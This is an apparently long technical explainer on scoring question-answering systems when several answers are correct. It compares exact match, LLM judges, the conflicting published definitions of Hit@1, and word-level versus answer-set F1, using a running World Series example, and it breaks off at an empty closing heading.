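# Scoring question answering when several answers are correct: Hit@1, F1 and language-model judges

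## Questions with several correct answers

A question-answering test measures how often a model answers questions correctly. It consists of a question, the model's output, one or more reference answers stored with the dataset, and a scoring rule that compares the output with the references and returns a number. If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the reference answer is "Paris", almost any sensible rule gives the same result. The choice of rule starts to matter when several different outputs should get full credit.

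The most common scoring rule, exact match, is also the most rigid, because it accepts an answer only if it is the same string as a reference after simple clean-up. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard test sets) for language models. Of these, 81.3% used exact match for at least some answers, and 40.7% used nothing else. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to decide whether an answer is correct, was used in 17.1% and was the only metric in 3.1%. The review includes papers only up to 2024, so the share of benchmarks using judges has probably grown since.

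### Wordings, sets and ambiguity

In the simplest case, a question has one answer with several wordings, called aliases. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a benchmark of questions with list answers, uses "NE Patriots" and "New England Patriots", two names for the same American football team, to show how exact match penalizes correct answers. Datasets often store several acceptable wordings for one question, and a sensible scorer uses the best match among them, so the output doesn't need to include every wording. *SAGE-QA* (2026) does this for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, by having an LLM judge compare the output with each human reference separately and taking the highest score.

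Some questions have several correct answers that are distinct, rather than aliases of one another. One ListQA question asks which Bruno Mars songs were nominated for a choreography award between 2010 and 2024, with Mars as both performer and choreographer. The correct answers are "The Lazy Song", "Treasure" and "Finesse (Remix)". A question's reference set is all the distinct answers that the dataset lists for it. For some questions, a full list is impractical. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Name three cities in Europe", which two people can answer perfectly without naming any of the same cities.

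Other questions have several correct answers because they are ambiguous or because people can answer them at several levels of detail. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) separates these two cases. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has the answer Tbilisi if Georgia is the country and Atlanta if it is the US state. "Where is the Colosseum?" has the answers Rome, Italy and Europe, which are all true at once. Both questions produce varied answers, which earlier methods took as a sign of ambiguity. Lee and colleagues instead call a question ambiguous only if it has two valid answers that cannot both be true under a single interpretation. By that test, 206 questions from the AmbigNQ dataset that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous are not ambiguous. One asks for the location of the oldest bristlecone pine, and its answers name a peak, a state and a country.

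No scoring rule is obviously right for such questions. If the reference set holds both Tbilisi and Atlanta, a system earns credit for either guess, although the person asking presumably had one place in mind. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) count only a request for clarification as correct for questions that they made vague on purpose. When answers at several levels of detail are true, it is hard to decide which should earn credit. The Colosseum is in Europe, for example, but that answer doesn't help a tourist. The judge prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) allows no credit for answers broader or narrower than the reference, so the score depends on which level the dataset happens to list. "Italy" is wrong if the dataset lists only "Rome", but right if it lists "Italy".

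### Any one answer, or all of them

The same reference set can apply to a question that asks for every correct answer and to one that asks for only one. Goloburda and colleagues started with questions that implicitly ask for every valid answer. They had GPT-5 reword each question to ask for a single answer, and people checked the results. For example, a question asking for the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War became "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War."

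The reference set (Royalists and Parliamentarians) is the same for the original and reworded questions, but "Royalists" is only half an answer to the original and a complete answer to the reworded one. Giving full marks for any match therefore suits the reworded question but is too lenient for the original, while requiring the whole set is too strict for the reworded question. Yotkova and colleagues' scale of correctness includes a "partial" grade, ranked below a complete answer, for cases such as naming two cities when three are required.

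When a data file lists five strings under one question, they may be five aliases of one answer, five answers that are all required, five answers of which one is enough, or answers to five readings of a vague question. The difference is easy to overlook because the file looks the same in every case. Someone has to decide which case applies, and that decision is as much a part of the scoring rule as any formula.

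### Knowledge graphs and the World Series question

Questions often have several distinct answers in knowledge graph question answering, where a system answers questions from a database of entities joined by named relations. The database stores each fact as a triple of head, relation and tail, such as "Jamaica, language spoken, English". *BYOKG-RAG* (Mavromatis, Adeshina and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as finding the set of entities in the graph that correctly answer the question, so a single answer is a set of size one.

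Most of the examples here come from two datasets, WebQSP and ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ). *The Value of Semantic Parse Labeling for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2016) introduced WebQSP, which pairs 4,737 fairly simple questions with database queries that retrieve their answers from Freebase, a large general-knowledge graph. *The Web as a Knowledge-base for Answering Complex Questions* (Talmor and Berant, 2018) introduced CWQ, which has 34,689 questions. Talmor and Berant automatically made the WebQSP queries more complex, paid crowd workers to phrase the new queries as natural questions, and ran the queries on Freebase to get the answers.

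Mavromatis and colleagues use the CWQ question "In what years did Stan Kasten's organization win the World Series?" as a case study for their retrieval system. Answering it takes more than one step through the graph. A leadership link connects Kasten, a baseball executive, to the Los Angeles Dodgers, and further links connect the Dodgers to their championships. The reference set consists of the World Series of 1959, 1963, 1965, 1981 and 1988. It lacks later titles, such as the back-to-back championships that MLB.com mentions in *With history in sight, Dodgers taking October 'one day at a time'*. The plural "years" suggests that a complete answer lists every winning year.

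### Matching strings, counting answers and asking a judge

String clean-up usually lowercases the text, deletes punctuation and articles such as "the", and collapses extra spaces. After clean-up, "The 1963 World Series." and "1963 world series" are identical, so exact match treats them as a match. Containment is a looser check that only requires the reference string to appear somewhere in the model's output.

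Exact match and containment both misjudge some answers to the World Series question. The question asks for years, but the references are names of events, such as "1963 World Series". A model that answers "1963" is right, but both methods mark it wrong, because the answer neither matches the longer reference nor contains it. Marking a correct answer wrong is a strict error. Containment correctly accepts "They won the 1963 World Series", which exact match rejects, but it also accepts "The Dodgers lost the 1963 World Series". Marking a wrong answer correct is a lenient error.

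Strict scorers can very often mark acceptable answers wrong. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) audited more than 37,000 answers that the official scorers of six benchmarks had marked wrong. The benchmarks test short answers to questions about images. On those with a lot of text in the images, up to half of these answers were acceptable but in an unexpected form. The auditor was itself an LLM judge, but it had a precision of 97.6% when checked against people, and a second judge found the same pattern. It is unclear how far the figure applies to questions without images. The choice of scorer mattered far more for answers copied from text and answers with several parts than for single values, so it may also matter for lists of World Series titles.

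Once a scorer can decide whether one answer matches one reference, it can count. Let $A$ be the set of distinct answers that the model gives and $R$ the reference set. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap R|}{|R|}.$$

Precision is the share of the given answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the reference set that the model found. Suppose the scorer accepts bare years, and a model answers the World Series question with "1963, 1978 and 1988". The Dodgers lost in 1978, so precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/5. Answering only "1963" gives perfect precision but a recall of 1/5, while listing every year from 1950 to 1999 gives perfect recall but a precision of 1/10. Neither number is much use alone when the task is to give the complete set and nothing else.

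*A²Search* (2025) counts two synonyms for the same reference answer as one hit, so a system that outputs only those two gets a precision of 50%. This is a harsh penalty for adding a helpful alias ("New York City, also known as NYC"), but counting two hits would let a system raise its score by rephrasing the same answer.

An LLM judge can accept correct answers that fail string checks because they are worded differently. Most judges for factual questions are reference-based, meaning that the prompt includes the reference answers. In a typical prompt, from *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), the judge receives the question, the reference answer, other acceptable answers and the model's answer, and returns a one-word verdict. The judge should accept equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats, so "1963" has a good chance of passing.

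But under the prompt's instructions, each acceptable answer on the list also counts as a full answer, and an output that offers several possible answers for the same target without choosing one is incorrect. This is reasonable for questions with one answer and a few aliases, which is what the prompt is for. If someone reused it for the World Series question and listed the five titles as acceptable answers, "1963" alone would get full marks, and a judge that followed the instructions literally might reject the complete list for failing to choose. Replacing string matching with a judge therefore doesn't settle whether an output must give any one of the correct answers or all of them.

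### What it means to validate a metric

Validating a metric means stating what it should measure, obtaining trusted labels for that, and testing whether the metric reproduces them. Bean and colleagues describe a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting score supports claims about the phenomenon. Only 53.4% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence of it. Their first recommendation is to define the phenomenon precisely before building anything. For the World Series question, the ability to name a title and the ability to name every title and no others are different phenomena, so a metric can be valid for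 one and misleading for the other.

The trusted labels normally come from people. *AutoMetrics* (2025) calls a metric's correlation with such labels criterion validity. Human labels are expensive, so researchers limit how many they collect. Yotkova and colleagues used an LLM-assisted pipeline to sort 8,827 answers into eight classes, from exact to contradictory, and had people relabel 1,638 of them, with substantial agreement. They then tested whether metrics give higher scores to answers from better classes. BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences, ordered 51.57% of answer pairs correctly, barely better than chance. Their own metric, which turns each question and answer into a statement and checks whether the model's statement and the reference statement imply each other, ordered 77.70% correctly. This is decent evidence against word overlap, but not much evidence about LLM judges,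 which the comparison did not include.

A metric can be tested at three levels: the individual answer, the total score and the ranking of systems. It can easily pass at one level and fail at another. If people accept 70 of 100 answers, a metric that wrongly rejects 10 of those and wrongly accepts 10 others also reports 70%, even though it is wrong about 20 answers. A metric that scores every system ten points too low still ranks them correctly. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares graders with people on estimated accuracy and on alignment with human verdicts, and separately checks how much the ranking of models shifts when a different language model grades the answers. In that paper, language models that matched answers against a reference gave accuracy estimates close to the human ones, while the multiple-choice format gave the highest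 estimates.

Comparing rankings of systems is the most lenient way to check a judge. An extreme example comes from document search, where graders decide whether a document is relevant to a query. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) includes a baseline that labels every document without a human label irrelevant. Its labels agreed with human labels less than would be expected by chance, yet the ranking of search systems it produced had a correlation of 0.70 with the ranking from human labels. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more systems of varied quality raises such correlations, even if the judge cannot distinguish between the best few systems, which are usually the ones people care about.

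Rankings of only a few systems are noisy. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on nine systems. Two judges scored 0.889 and one scored 0.167, where 1 means the same order as the human ranking. But nine systems make only 36 pairs, and the ranking statistic alone was not enough to tell whether any judge's disagreement with the human ranking was systematic or random.

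Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran validated a metric for list answers this way. The metric pairs each element of the model's list with an element of the reference list, has an LLM judge grade each pair, and combines precision and recall into one score. People graded 3,313 list elements from 571 combinations of question and model. The metric's scores correlated at 0.965 with the scores from human grades, though they were slightly lower. This strongly supports using the metric to score individual questions. However, the human grades cover three models and the benchmark ranks 34, so the order of closely matched models near the top depends on the judge being equally strict with all of them.

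## Hit@1 and its conflicting definitions

Papers on knowledge graph question answering usually report a score called Hit@1 or Hits@1. They calculate it in several ways, and the same output can score 0 under one calculation and 1 under another. Anyone testing whether Hit@1 agrees with human graders therefore first needs to find out which calculation a paper used.

### Ranked lists and unordered sets

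Hit@1 comes from information retrieval, where a search engine returns a list of results with the best one first. Hit@k is 1 if at least one of the first $k$ results is correct, and 0 otherwise. If $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the results in order and $R$ is the reference set, then

$$\text{Hit@}k = \mathbb{1}\big[\{a_1, \dots, a_k\} \cap R \neq \emptyset\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The published score is the average over all questions. *Semantic Search over 9 Million Mathematical Theorems* (2026) uses Hit@k to test a search engine for theorems, and *CrossModalQA* (2026), a benchmark for finding relevant images and articles, uses it with $k$ set to 1, 5 and 10. The evaluator chooses $k$ in advance, so every system gets the same number of tries. With $k = 1$, only the top result counts.

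Some systems for knowledge graph question answering produce a ranking that Hit@1 can score. *Knowledge-enhanced Iterative Instruction Generation and Reasoning for Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) treats the task as ranking and gives every candidate entity a probability. Hits@1 then checks whether the most probable entity is in the reference set. *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2026) reorders a language model's candidate answers. It reports hits at several cutoffs, on the grounds that scoring only the top answer is an incomplete evaluation.

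Even for ranked lists, Hit@$k$ has more than one definition. *Neural Methods for Logical Reasoning Over Knowledge Graphs* (2022) checks the rank of each correct answer separately and averages the results. If a question has five correct answers and three of them rank in the top ten, the score at $k = 10$ is 3/5 instead of 1, so this version of the metric is closer to recall than to a yes-or-no test.

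Other systems don't rank their answers. They translate the question into a query, often in SPARQL, a query language for graph databases, and the database returns every entity that satisfies it. A query for the Dodgers' titles returns a set in which no title is a better answer than another. Some queries sort their results, for example to find the most recent title. *T2S-Metrics* (Taghzouti, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a software library for scoring such systems, therefore lists Hit@k among the ranking metrics, separately from F1 over answer sets. Its input format has a field for whether order matters.

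For a while, query-writing systems mostly reported F1 and systems that retrieve and rank entities reported Hits@1, as the survey *Complex Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2021) found. *RnG-KBQA* (2021) presents a query-writing system and leaves that system's Hits@1 entry blank in its WebQSP results, where the column is for systems that can predict only one entity.

Language models made this division harder to maintain. They can write queries, pick from lists of candidates or answer in prose, and researchers want to compare all of these methods in one table. To fill in the Hits@1 column, researchers have to decide which answer counts as the "top" one when the answers are unranked.

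### Definitions in use

Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ be the answers in the order in which they appear in the output, and let $A$ be the set of those answers. The definition closest to the original checks only the first one:

$$\text{first-answer Hit@1} = \mathbb{1}[a_1 \in R].$$

*Memory-augmented Query Reconstruction for LLM-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for MemQ, a system that plans in ordinary language and then assembles a SPARQL query from stored pieces. An earlier paper by some of the same people, *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2024), illustrates the formula with a question whose correct answer is "apple". A model that answers "pear, apple, banana" scores 0.

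The main alternative gives credit for a correct answer anywhere in the output:

$$\text{any-answer hit} = \mathbb{1}[A \cap R \neq \emptyset].$$

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) call this quantity Hit@1 in *Ontology-Guided Reverse Thinking Makes Large Language Models Stronger*. In their example, the question is "What religion does India follow?", the reference answer is "Hinduism", and the output "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" scores 1. They reason that Hit@1 scores the model's most probable output, and their method produces only one output, so the whole list counts as the top prediction. *LLM-based Discriminative Reasoning for Knowledge Graph Question Answering* gives the same formula as an example of a miscalculation of Hits@1.

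ChatKBQA, a query-writing system, applies the overlap test to the results of one query. Such systems can propose several queries for a question, and some of them may fail to run. If $q_1$ is the first predicted query that runs and $A(q_1)$ is the set of entities it returns, then

$$\text{first-query hit} = \mathbb{1}[A(q_1) \cap R \neq \emptyset].$$

The "1" here is the rank of a query, and a single query can return dozens of entities. The first-ranked query counts as a hit if any of those entities is a correct answer.

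A looser version skips the step of splitting the output into answers and searches the raw text $T$ for a reference string:

$$\text{text hit} = \mathbb{1}[\text{some } r \in R \text{ appears in } T].$$

In *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this rule in the official code of RoG and GNN-RAG, although both systems' papers describe a ranking-based Hits@1. The rule is the same as the containment check, so it has the same lenient errors.

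*Interactive-KBQA* (2024) recommends F1 for unordered answer sets but also reports Random Hits@1, which picks one of the returned answers at random, checks it, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. *MCTS-KBQA* (2025) also reports Random Hits@1, again with F1 as the main score. The chance that a random pick is correct is the precision of the returned set, so Random Hits@1 estimates precision with some sampling noise. It would be simpler to report precision itself.

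### One name for several calculations

Yuan, Deng and colleagues (2026) surveyed these definitions in an appendix to *RouterKGQA* so they could compare their system with earlier ones. They found that RoG and GCR, which both use a language model to choose answers from candidates, compute the same any-answer quantity, called Hits@1 in RoG's paper and Hit in GCR's.

They also found that MemQ's first-answer score depends on the order in which the database engine returns entities, which has nothing to do with confidence. If a query returns the five World Series titles in the reference set along with two wrong ones, MemQ's score for the question depends on which of the seven the engine returns first. Another engine could give a different score for the same query on the same data. The formula matches the original meaning of Hits@1, but the query results aren't ranked.

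Yuan and colleagues therefore applied one overlap rule to every system they could run. They used the first query that runs for query-writing systems, and the answer set from the first reasoning step for systems that filter candidates with a language model. This removes the effect of database order, but their results table is still not fully comparable because they copied the original papers' figures for systems without public code.

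The same inconsistency can occur within a single paper. Mavromatis and colleagues report "Hit" in their main text, which is 1 if the model generates any correct answer, but call it "Hit@1" in an appendix. A score of 73.6% on their 500-question subset of CWQ appears under both names, so they are clearly the same measure. For medical exam questions, they also report "Hit@2", where the "2" refers to the number of attempts rather than positions in a ranking. It measures whether either the answer based on the knowledge graph or the model's original answer is correct.

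Many descriptions of Hit@1 are too vague to tell which calculation was used. *PGDA-KGQA* (2025) defines Hits@1 as the share of questions for which "the top-ranked prediction is correct". Its system keeps up to ten candidates while generating queries, and the top-ranked prediction could be one entity or everything that the best query returns. Reading a paper carefully doesn't always help, since Zhou and colleagues found code that contradicts the description. Running the scorer on an output like "pear, apple, banana", where pear is wrong and a later answer is correct, is safer. A score of 0 means that the scorer checks only the first answer, and a score of 1 means that it accepts a correct answer anywhere in the list.

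The definition of Hit@1 affects published scores. RoG's original Hits@1 was 85.7% on WebQSP and 62.6% on CWQ. Xu and colleagues say that this "is not calculated in the right way", and their own run of RoG scored 79.5% and 56.7%. Yuan and colleagues also reran RoG but kept the any-answer rule, and got 86.2% and 61.7%, close to the original figures. The two reruns had almost the same F1, so most of the roughly six-point drop in Xu and colleagues' run probably comes from the definition rather than from other differences between runs.

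The choice of definition can also change which system appears better. On WebQSP, Xu and colleagues report a first-answer score of 84.1% for MemQ, which is lower than the 86.3% Yuan and colleagues measured for ChatKBQA with the overlap rule. But when Yuan and colleagues scored MemQ with the overlap rule too, it got 88.7%, higher than ChatKBQA. The same reversal happens on CWQ. This comparison is less clean than the one for RoG because MemQ's F1 in the rerun was well below its published value, but a lower F1 is unlikely to explain a higher Hits@1.

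### Scoring the World Series question

Three outputs for the World Series question show how the definitions differ. The reference years are 1959, 1963, 1965, 1981 and 1988, and the scorer accepts bare years.

| Output | First-answer Hit@1 | Any-answer hit | Expected Random Hits@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1988" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "2020", then all five reference years | 0 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Every year from 1955 to 1988 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |

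The any-answer hit gives all three outputs full marks, although the first leaves out four of the five reference years and the last is close to useless. First-answer Hit@1 separates them, but it scores a single year above a list with all five. Answer-set F1 is 0.91 for the list that starts with 2020, 0.33 for "1988" and 0.26 for the long list.

Both zeros depend on the reference set. The Dodgers did win in 2020, and in 1955 while they were still in Brooklyn, but the dataset lists neither title. First-answer Hit@1 is very sensitive to such gaps because it scores only one answer. Moving 2020 to the end of its list would change that list's score from zero to one, and so would starting the long list in 1959. The long list would then get a perfect score even though it contains 25 years outside the reference set.

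### What each definition rewards

First-answer Hit@1 measures whether a system's first answer is correct. This is useful if the order reflects the system's confidence, or if people are likely to read only the first answer. The metric encourages a system to start with the answer most likely to be correct. Later answers don't affect the score, whether they complete the list or fill it with errors.

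The any-answer hit measures whether a system found at least one correct answer, so one out of five is enough. Liu and colleagues describe it as a measure of "answer coverage", but it doesn't measure how many of the correct answers the system found. It is more useful for checking an intermediate step. If a retrieval system passes a list of candidates to a filter, an any-answer hit of 0 means that the filter has no correct answer to choose.

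As a final score, the any-answer hit favors long lists. Adding an answer can turn a 0 into a 1 but can never turn a 1 into a 0, so a system that is unsure should always list another guess. Suppose that each guess has a 20% chance of being correct, independently of the others. The chance of at least one hit in $n$ guesses is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^n,$$

which is 20% for one guess, 67% for five and 89% for ten. Real guesses are not independent, so the exact numbers will differ, but more guesses can only help. Ordinary Hit@k has the same property within its first $k$ results, but there the evaluator fixes $k$. With an any-answer hit, $k$ is the length of the output, and the system decides how long that is.

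Yuan and colleagues give the example question "Which U.S. president graduated from Harvard and assumed office after 2000?" Their system first finds a path through the knowledge graph to all US presidents, then applies the two conditions. If it skipped both conditions and returned every president, the answer would be useless, but the any-answer hit would still be 1.

Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. When they removed all such conditions from a version of their system, Hits@1 on CWQ rose from 88.05% to 88.28%, but F1 fell sharply. Removing the language-model filter from GCR raised its Hits@1 on WebQSP from 91.68% to 92.13%, the highest in the paper. These increases are too small to show that filtering hurts Hits@1, but a team looking only at Hits@1 would see no reason to filter, even though filtering makes the answers much better.

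### When one correct answer is enough

The best argument for a hit-based score is that some people need only one correct answer, as with the "Name one of" questions from Goloburda and colleagues. However, this argument supports first-answer Hit@1 much better than the any-answer hit. A person who reads "Christianity, Hinduism, Islam" and needs one correct answer still doesn't know which one to use. The any-answer hit reflects how useful the list is to them only if they can recognize the right answer or easily check each candidate. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may be able to do this, but someone who asks a factual question because they don't know the answer rarely can.

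The any-answer hit is easier to justify when the output is an unordered set, because the score doesn't depend on the order in which a database returns its results. Yuan and colleagues chose it for this reason. It also penalizes systems less for gaps in the reference set, as with the list that starts with 2020. But precision doesn't depend on order either, and it falls as the number of wrong answers grows.

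Many datasets have only one reference answer per question, but this is only a partial defense, because the two definitions can still give different scores when a system outputs several answers. The "apple" and "Hinduism" questions each have one reference answer, and their scores differ because the outputs list three answers. If the system must give exactly one answer, first-answer Hit@1, the any-answer hit and Random Hits@1 are all equal, however many answers the reference set contains.

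## F1 over words and F1 over answer sets

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, so unlike Hit@1 it can separate a system that finds one World Series title from a system that finds all five. If a scorer compares $m$ given items with $n$ reference items and finds $k$ matches, precision is $P = k/m$ and recall is $R = k/n$. F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R} = \frac{2 \cdot \frac{k}{m} \cdot \frac{k}{n}}{\frac{k}{m} + \frac{k}{n}} = \frac{2k}{n + m}.$$

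The F1 formula does not define an item. Researchers usually count words when they test reading comprehension and whole answers when they work on knowledge graphs. They call both scores F1, although the two can rank the same outputs in opposite orders.

### Counting words

Token F1 measures the word overlap between one answer string and one reference string, usually after the same clean-up as for exact match. It works well when the exact boundaries of an answer don't matter. If the reference is "early 1990s" and a model answers "in the early 1990s", exact match gives 0 and token F1 gives 0.80.

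Token F1 treats every word as equally important, so a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. The wrong answer "1990 World Series" shares two of its three words with the reference "1988 World Series", so its token F1 is $2 \cdot 2/(3+3) = 0.67$. The correct answer "1988" shares its only word and gets $2 \cdot 1/(3+1) = 0.50$, even though the year is the whole answer and "World Series" only repeats part of the question. Token F1 also gives "They won the 1963 World Series" and "They lost the 1963 World Series" the same score of 0.75 against the reference "1963 World Series".

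Lists make things worse. When a question has several references, scorers usually compute token F1 against each one and keep the best score. This makes sense if the references are aliases. If they are five different titles, a complete list has 15 words, of which only three match any one reference, so its score is $2 \cdot 3/(3+15) = 0.33$. Counting whole answers reverses the order of these outputs:

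| Output | Token F1, best reference | Answer-set F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "1990 World Series" | 0.67 | 0 |
| "1988" | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| All five titles | 0.33 | 1 |

If a paper doesn't say which F1 it reports, a reader can find out by running its scorer on the predicted answer "1990 World Series" with the reference "1988 World Series". A score of 0.67 means the scorer compares words, and a score of 0 means it compares whole answers.

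### Counting answers

The answer-set F1 scores given earlier for three World Series outputs follow from this formula with $n = 5$:

| Output | Matches $k$ | Answers given $m$ | Precision | Recall | Answer-set F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1988" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| "2020", then all five reference years | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 10/11 = 0.91 |
| Every year from 1955 to 1988 | 5 | 34 | 0.15 | 1 | 10/39 = 0.26 |

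The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs. An ordinary average of precision and recall would give the 34-year list 0.57, which is far too high for a list that is mostly wrong.

F1 also puts a price on guessing. Suppose that a list has $k$ matches among $m$ answers, and the system could add one more answer that has a probability $p$ of being a new match. The expected score after adding it is $2(k+p)/(n+m+1)$. This is higher than the current score exactly when

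$$p > \frac{k}{n+m},$$

which is half the current F1. A list that scores 0.8 gains from another answer only if that answer is more than 40% likely to be correct, but a list that scores 0.2 gains from anything above 10%. Since half of F1 is at most 0.5, a system that maximizes its expected F1 will often include answers that are more likely wrong than right. That's a reasonable way to compile candidates for someone to check, but a bad way to answer a person who will believe every item.

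The size of the reference set also affects F1. If the set has $n$ answers, giving a single correct answer scores $2/(n+1)$, which is 0.67 for a set of two and 0.25 for a set of seven. *QAMPARI* (2022), a benchmark of questions with many answers, reports a median of seven answers per test question, against a median of two in AmbigQA, an earlier dataset of ambiguous questions. A system that always gives one correct answer would therefore score much higher on AmbigQA, only because the reference sets there are smaller.

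All of this assumes the question asks for the complete set. "Royalists" fully answers Goloburda and colleagues' "Name one of" question about the English Civil War, but its answer-set F1 is only 0.67.

### Averages, duplicates and empty outputs

A benchmark can compute F1 for each question and average the results, or it can add up the matches, given answers and reference answers over all questions and apply the formula once. Suppose a system gives one answer, which is correct, to a question with one reference answer, and ten correct answers and no wrong ones to a question with 50. The two F1 scores are 1 and 0.33, so their average is 0.67. Adding up the counts first gives $k = 11$, $m = 11$ and $n = 51$, for an F1 of 0.35.

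Pooling makes sense if every answer is equally valuable, for example when filling a database. In a test of question answering, it gives too much weight to a few questions with very long answer lists. About 3.5% of the questions in the development and test sets of *QAMPARI* have more than 50 answers. The benchmark computes F1 for each question and then averages the scores, as most recent benchmarks do.

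The average of per-question F1 scores usually differs from the F1 computed from average precision and recall. One system tested on *QAMPARI* had an average precision of 28.2% and an average recall of 47.9%, which have a harmonic mean of 35.5%. Its reported F1 is 30.5%, because its precision and recall were far apart on many individual questions. A reader who recomputes F1 from the precision and recall columns of a results table and gets a different number has therefore found a difference in the order of averaging rather than an error.

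Scorers also need a rule for duplicates. Suppose a model answers the World Series question with "1988", "1988 World Series" and "World Series of 1988". If the scorer merges them first, the model has given one correct answer and gets 0.33. If the scorer allows one match per reference and counts the other two strings as wrong, as *A²Search* does with synonyms, the score is 2/8 = 0.25. If the scorer only checks whether each string matches some reference, it finds three matches and gives 6/8 = 0.75, which is clearly a bug. The choice between the two sensible rules depends on whether removing duplicates is part of the task. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for web research agents, treats removing duplicates as one of the main skills it tests.

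When a system gives no answer, precision is 0/0, but $2k/(n+m)$ is still defined and equals 0. If the reference set is also empty, the formula becomes 0/0 too, and the sensible convention is to give full marks, because returning nothing was correct. Evaluators should not drop unanswered questions from the average, because a system could then raise its score by leaving questions unanswered when its confidence is low. They could drop them by accident when using the DeepSearchQA judge prompt, which specifies NULL as the output for an empty response, so they have to convert each NULL to zero.

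### Which answer counts as which reference

Finding the value of $k$ in the formula is the hardest part of scoring free-text lists. The scorer only has to compare identifiers when a database query returns entities with unique ones, but when a language model writes the answers, the scorer has to decide whether "1988" is the same answer as "1988 World Series". *QAMPARI* stores aliases for each reference answer and counts the reference as found if any of them is among the given answers, so it misses correct wordings that nobody listed.

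An LLM judge can handle unlisted wordings, but comparing each of $m$ given answers with each of $n$ references takes $m \times n$ calls. The scorer also needs a rule to stop one reference from matching several answers. The metric that Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran designed for ListQA solves both problems by choosing the pairs before calling the judge. An example output is a numbered list containing "2020 World Series", "1963" and "1988".

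The scorer first splits the output into elements, using a text pattern that recognizes numbered items. The model's prompt specifies this format, and anything outside the list gets no credit. In one of the paper's examples, a model lists three undefeated college basketball teams with their years and records, then describes their tournament results in a sentence below the list. The scorer marks all three results as incorrect because they are outside the list.

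Next, the scorer computes the word overlap between every given answer and every reference. It uses ROUGE-1, a measure from research on summarization that is essentially token F1 under another name. For the World Series output, the scores are:

| Given answer | 1959 World Series | 1963 World Series | 1965 World Series | 1981 World Series | 1988 World Series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2020 World Series" | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
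| "1963" | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "1988" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The scorer then searches for the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. A simpler method, which always takes the highest-scoring pair first, could fail here because the wrong answer, "2020 World Series", has the highest individual scores. It could pair that answer with the 1988 title and leave the correct "1988" unmatched, for a total of at most 1.17. The search instead pairs "1963" and "1988" with their own titles and "2020 World Series" with any of the other three, for a total of 1.67.

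An LLM judge now grades each pair as correct or incorrect from only the question, one reference element and one given element. This takes three calls instead of 15. The judge should reject "2020 World Series" whichever title it is paired with. It should accept the bare years, because it is prompted not to penalize an answer for omitting what the question already implies. Unpaired given answers count as wrong. With $k = 2$, $m = 3$ and $n = 5$, the final score is 4/8 = 0.50.

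So word overlap is good enough for choosing which reference to compare an answer with, even though it is a poor test of whether the answer is correct. People checked 3,313 of these pairings and found that 3,303 were right. The method can fail when an alias shares no words with its reference. In a worked example about a film award, the wrong answer "Wonderlus" shares no words with the only reference left, and the scorer marks it wrong without consulting the judge. It would apparently do the same to the correct answer "NYC" if the reference were "New York City". Such cases seem to be rare in ListQA. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran matched elements by sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers and don't depend on shared words, the average scores of two models changed by less than 0.002. Word overlap may work less well on datasets with more abbreviations or translated names.

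### What the judge counts as one answer

Many ListQA questions ask for several attributes of each element, and the metric gives no partial credit within an element. One question asks for large sports venues that opened in California between 2017 and 2024, with the year, city, capacity, type and home teams of each. Claude Opus 4.6 lists three of the five venues. It gets two fully right but names only one of the Chase Center's two home teams, so that element counts as wrong and the score is $2 \cdot 2/(5+3) = 0.50$ instead of 0.75.

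The judge prompt is also inconsistent about extra information. It accepts "Malia Obama" with an unrequested birthday as the name of one of Barack Obama's children, but rejects a correct entry for Tom Brady's years at the New England Patriots if the answer adds career statistics, because they can't be confirmed from the reference. A judge could reasonably accept or reject a correct answer with an extra detail.

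For the 14.6% of questions whose answers have a required order, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran also report a version of the metric that pairs elements by position. A model that lists the first five jersey numbers retired by the Houston Rockets, but puts only one in the right place, scores 1.00 on the ordinary metric and 0.20 on the ordered one. The ordered version penalizes omissions heavily. A model that omits the first of five elements but lists the rest in order scores 0, because every element is in the wrong position.

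### Agreement with people, and with cheaper methods

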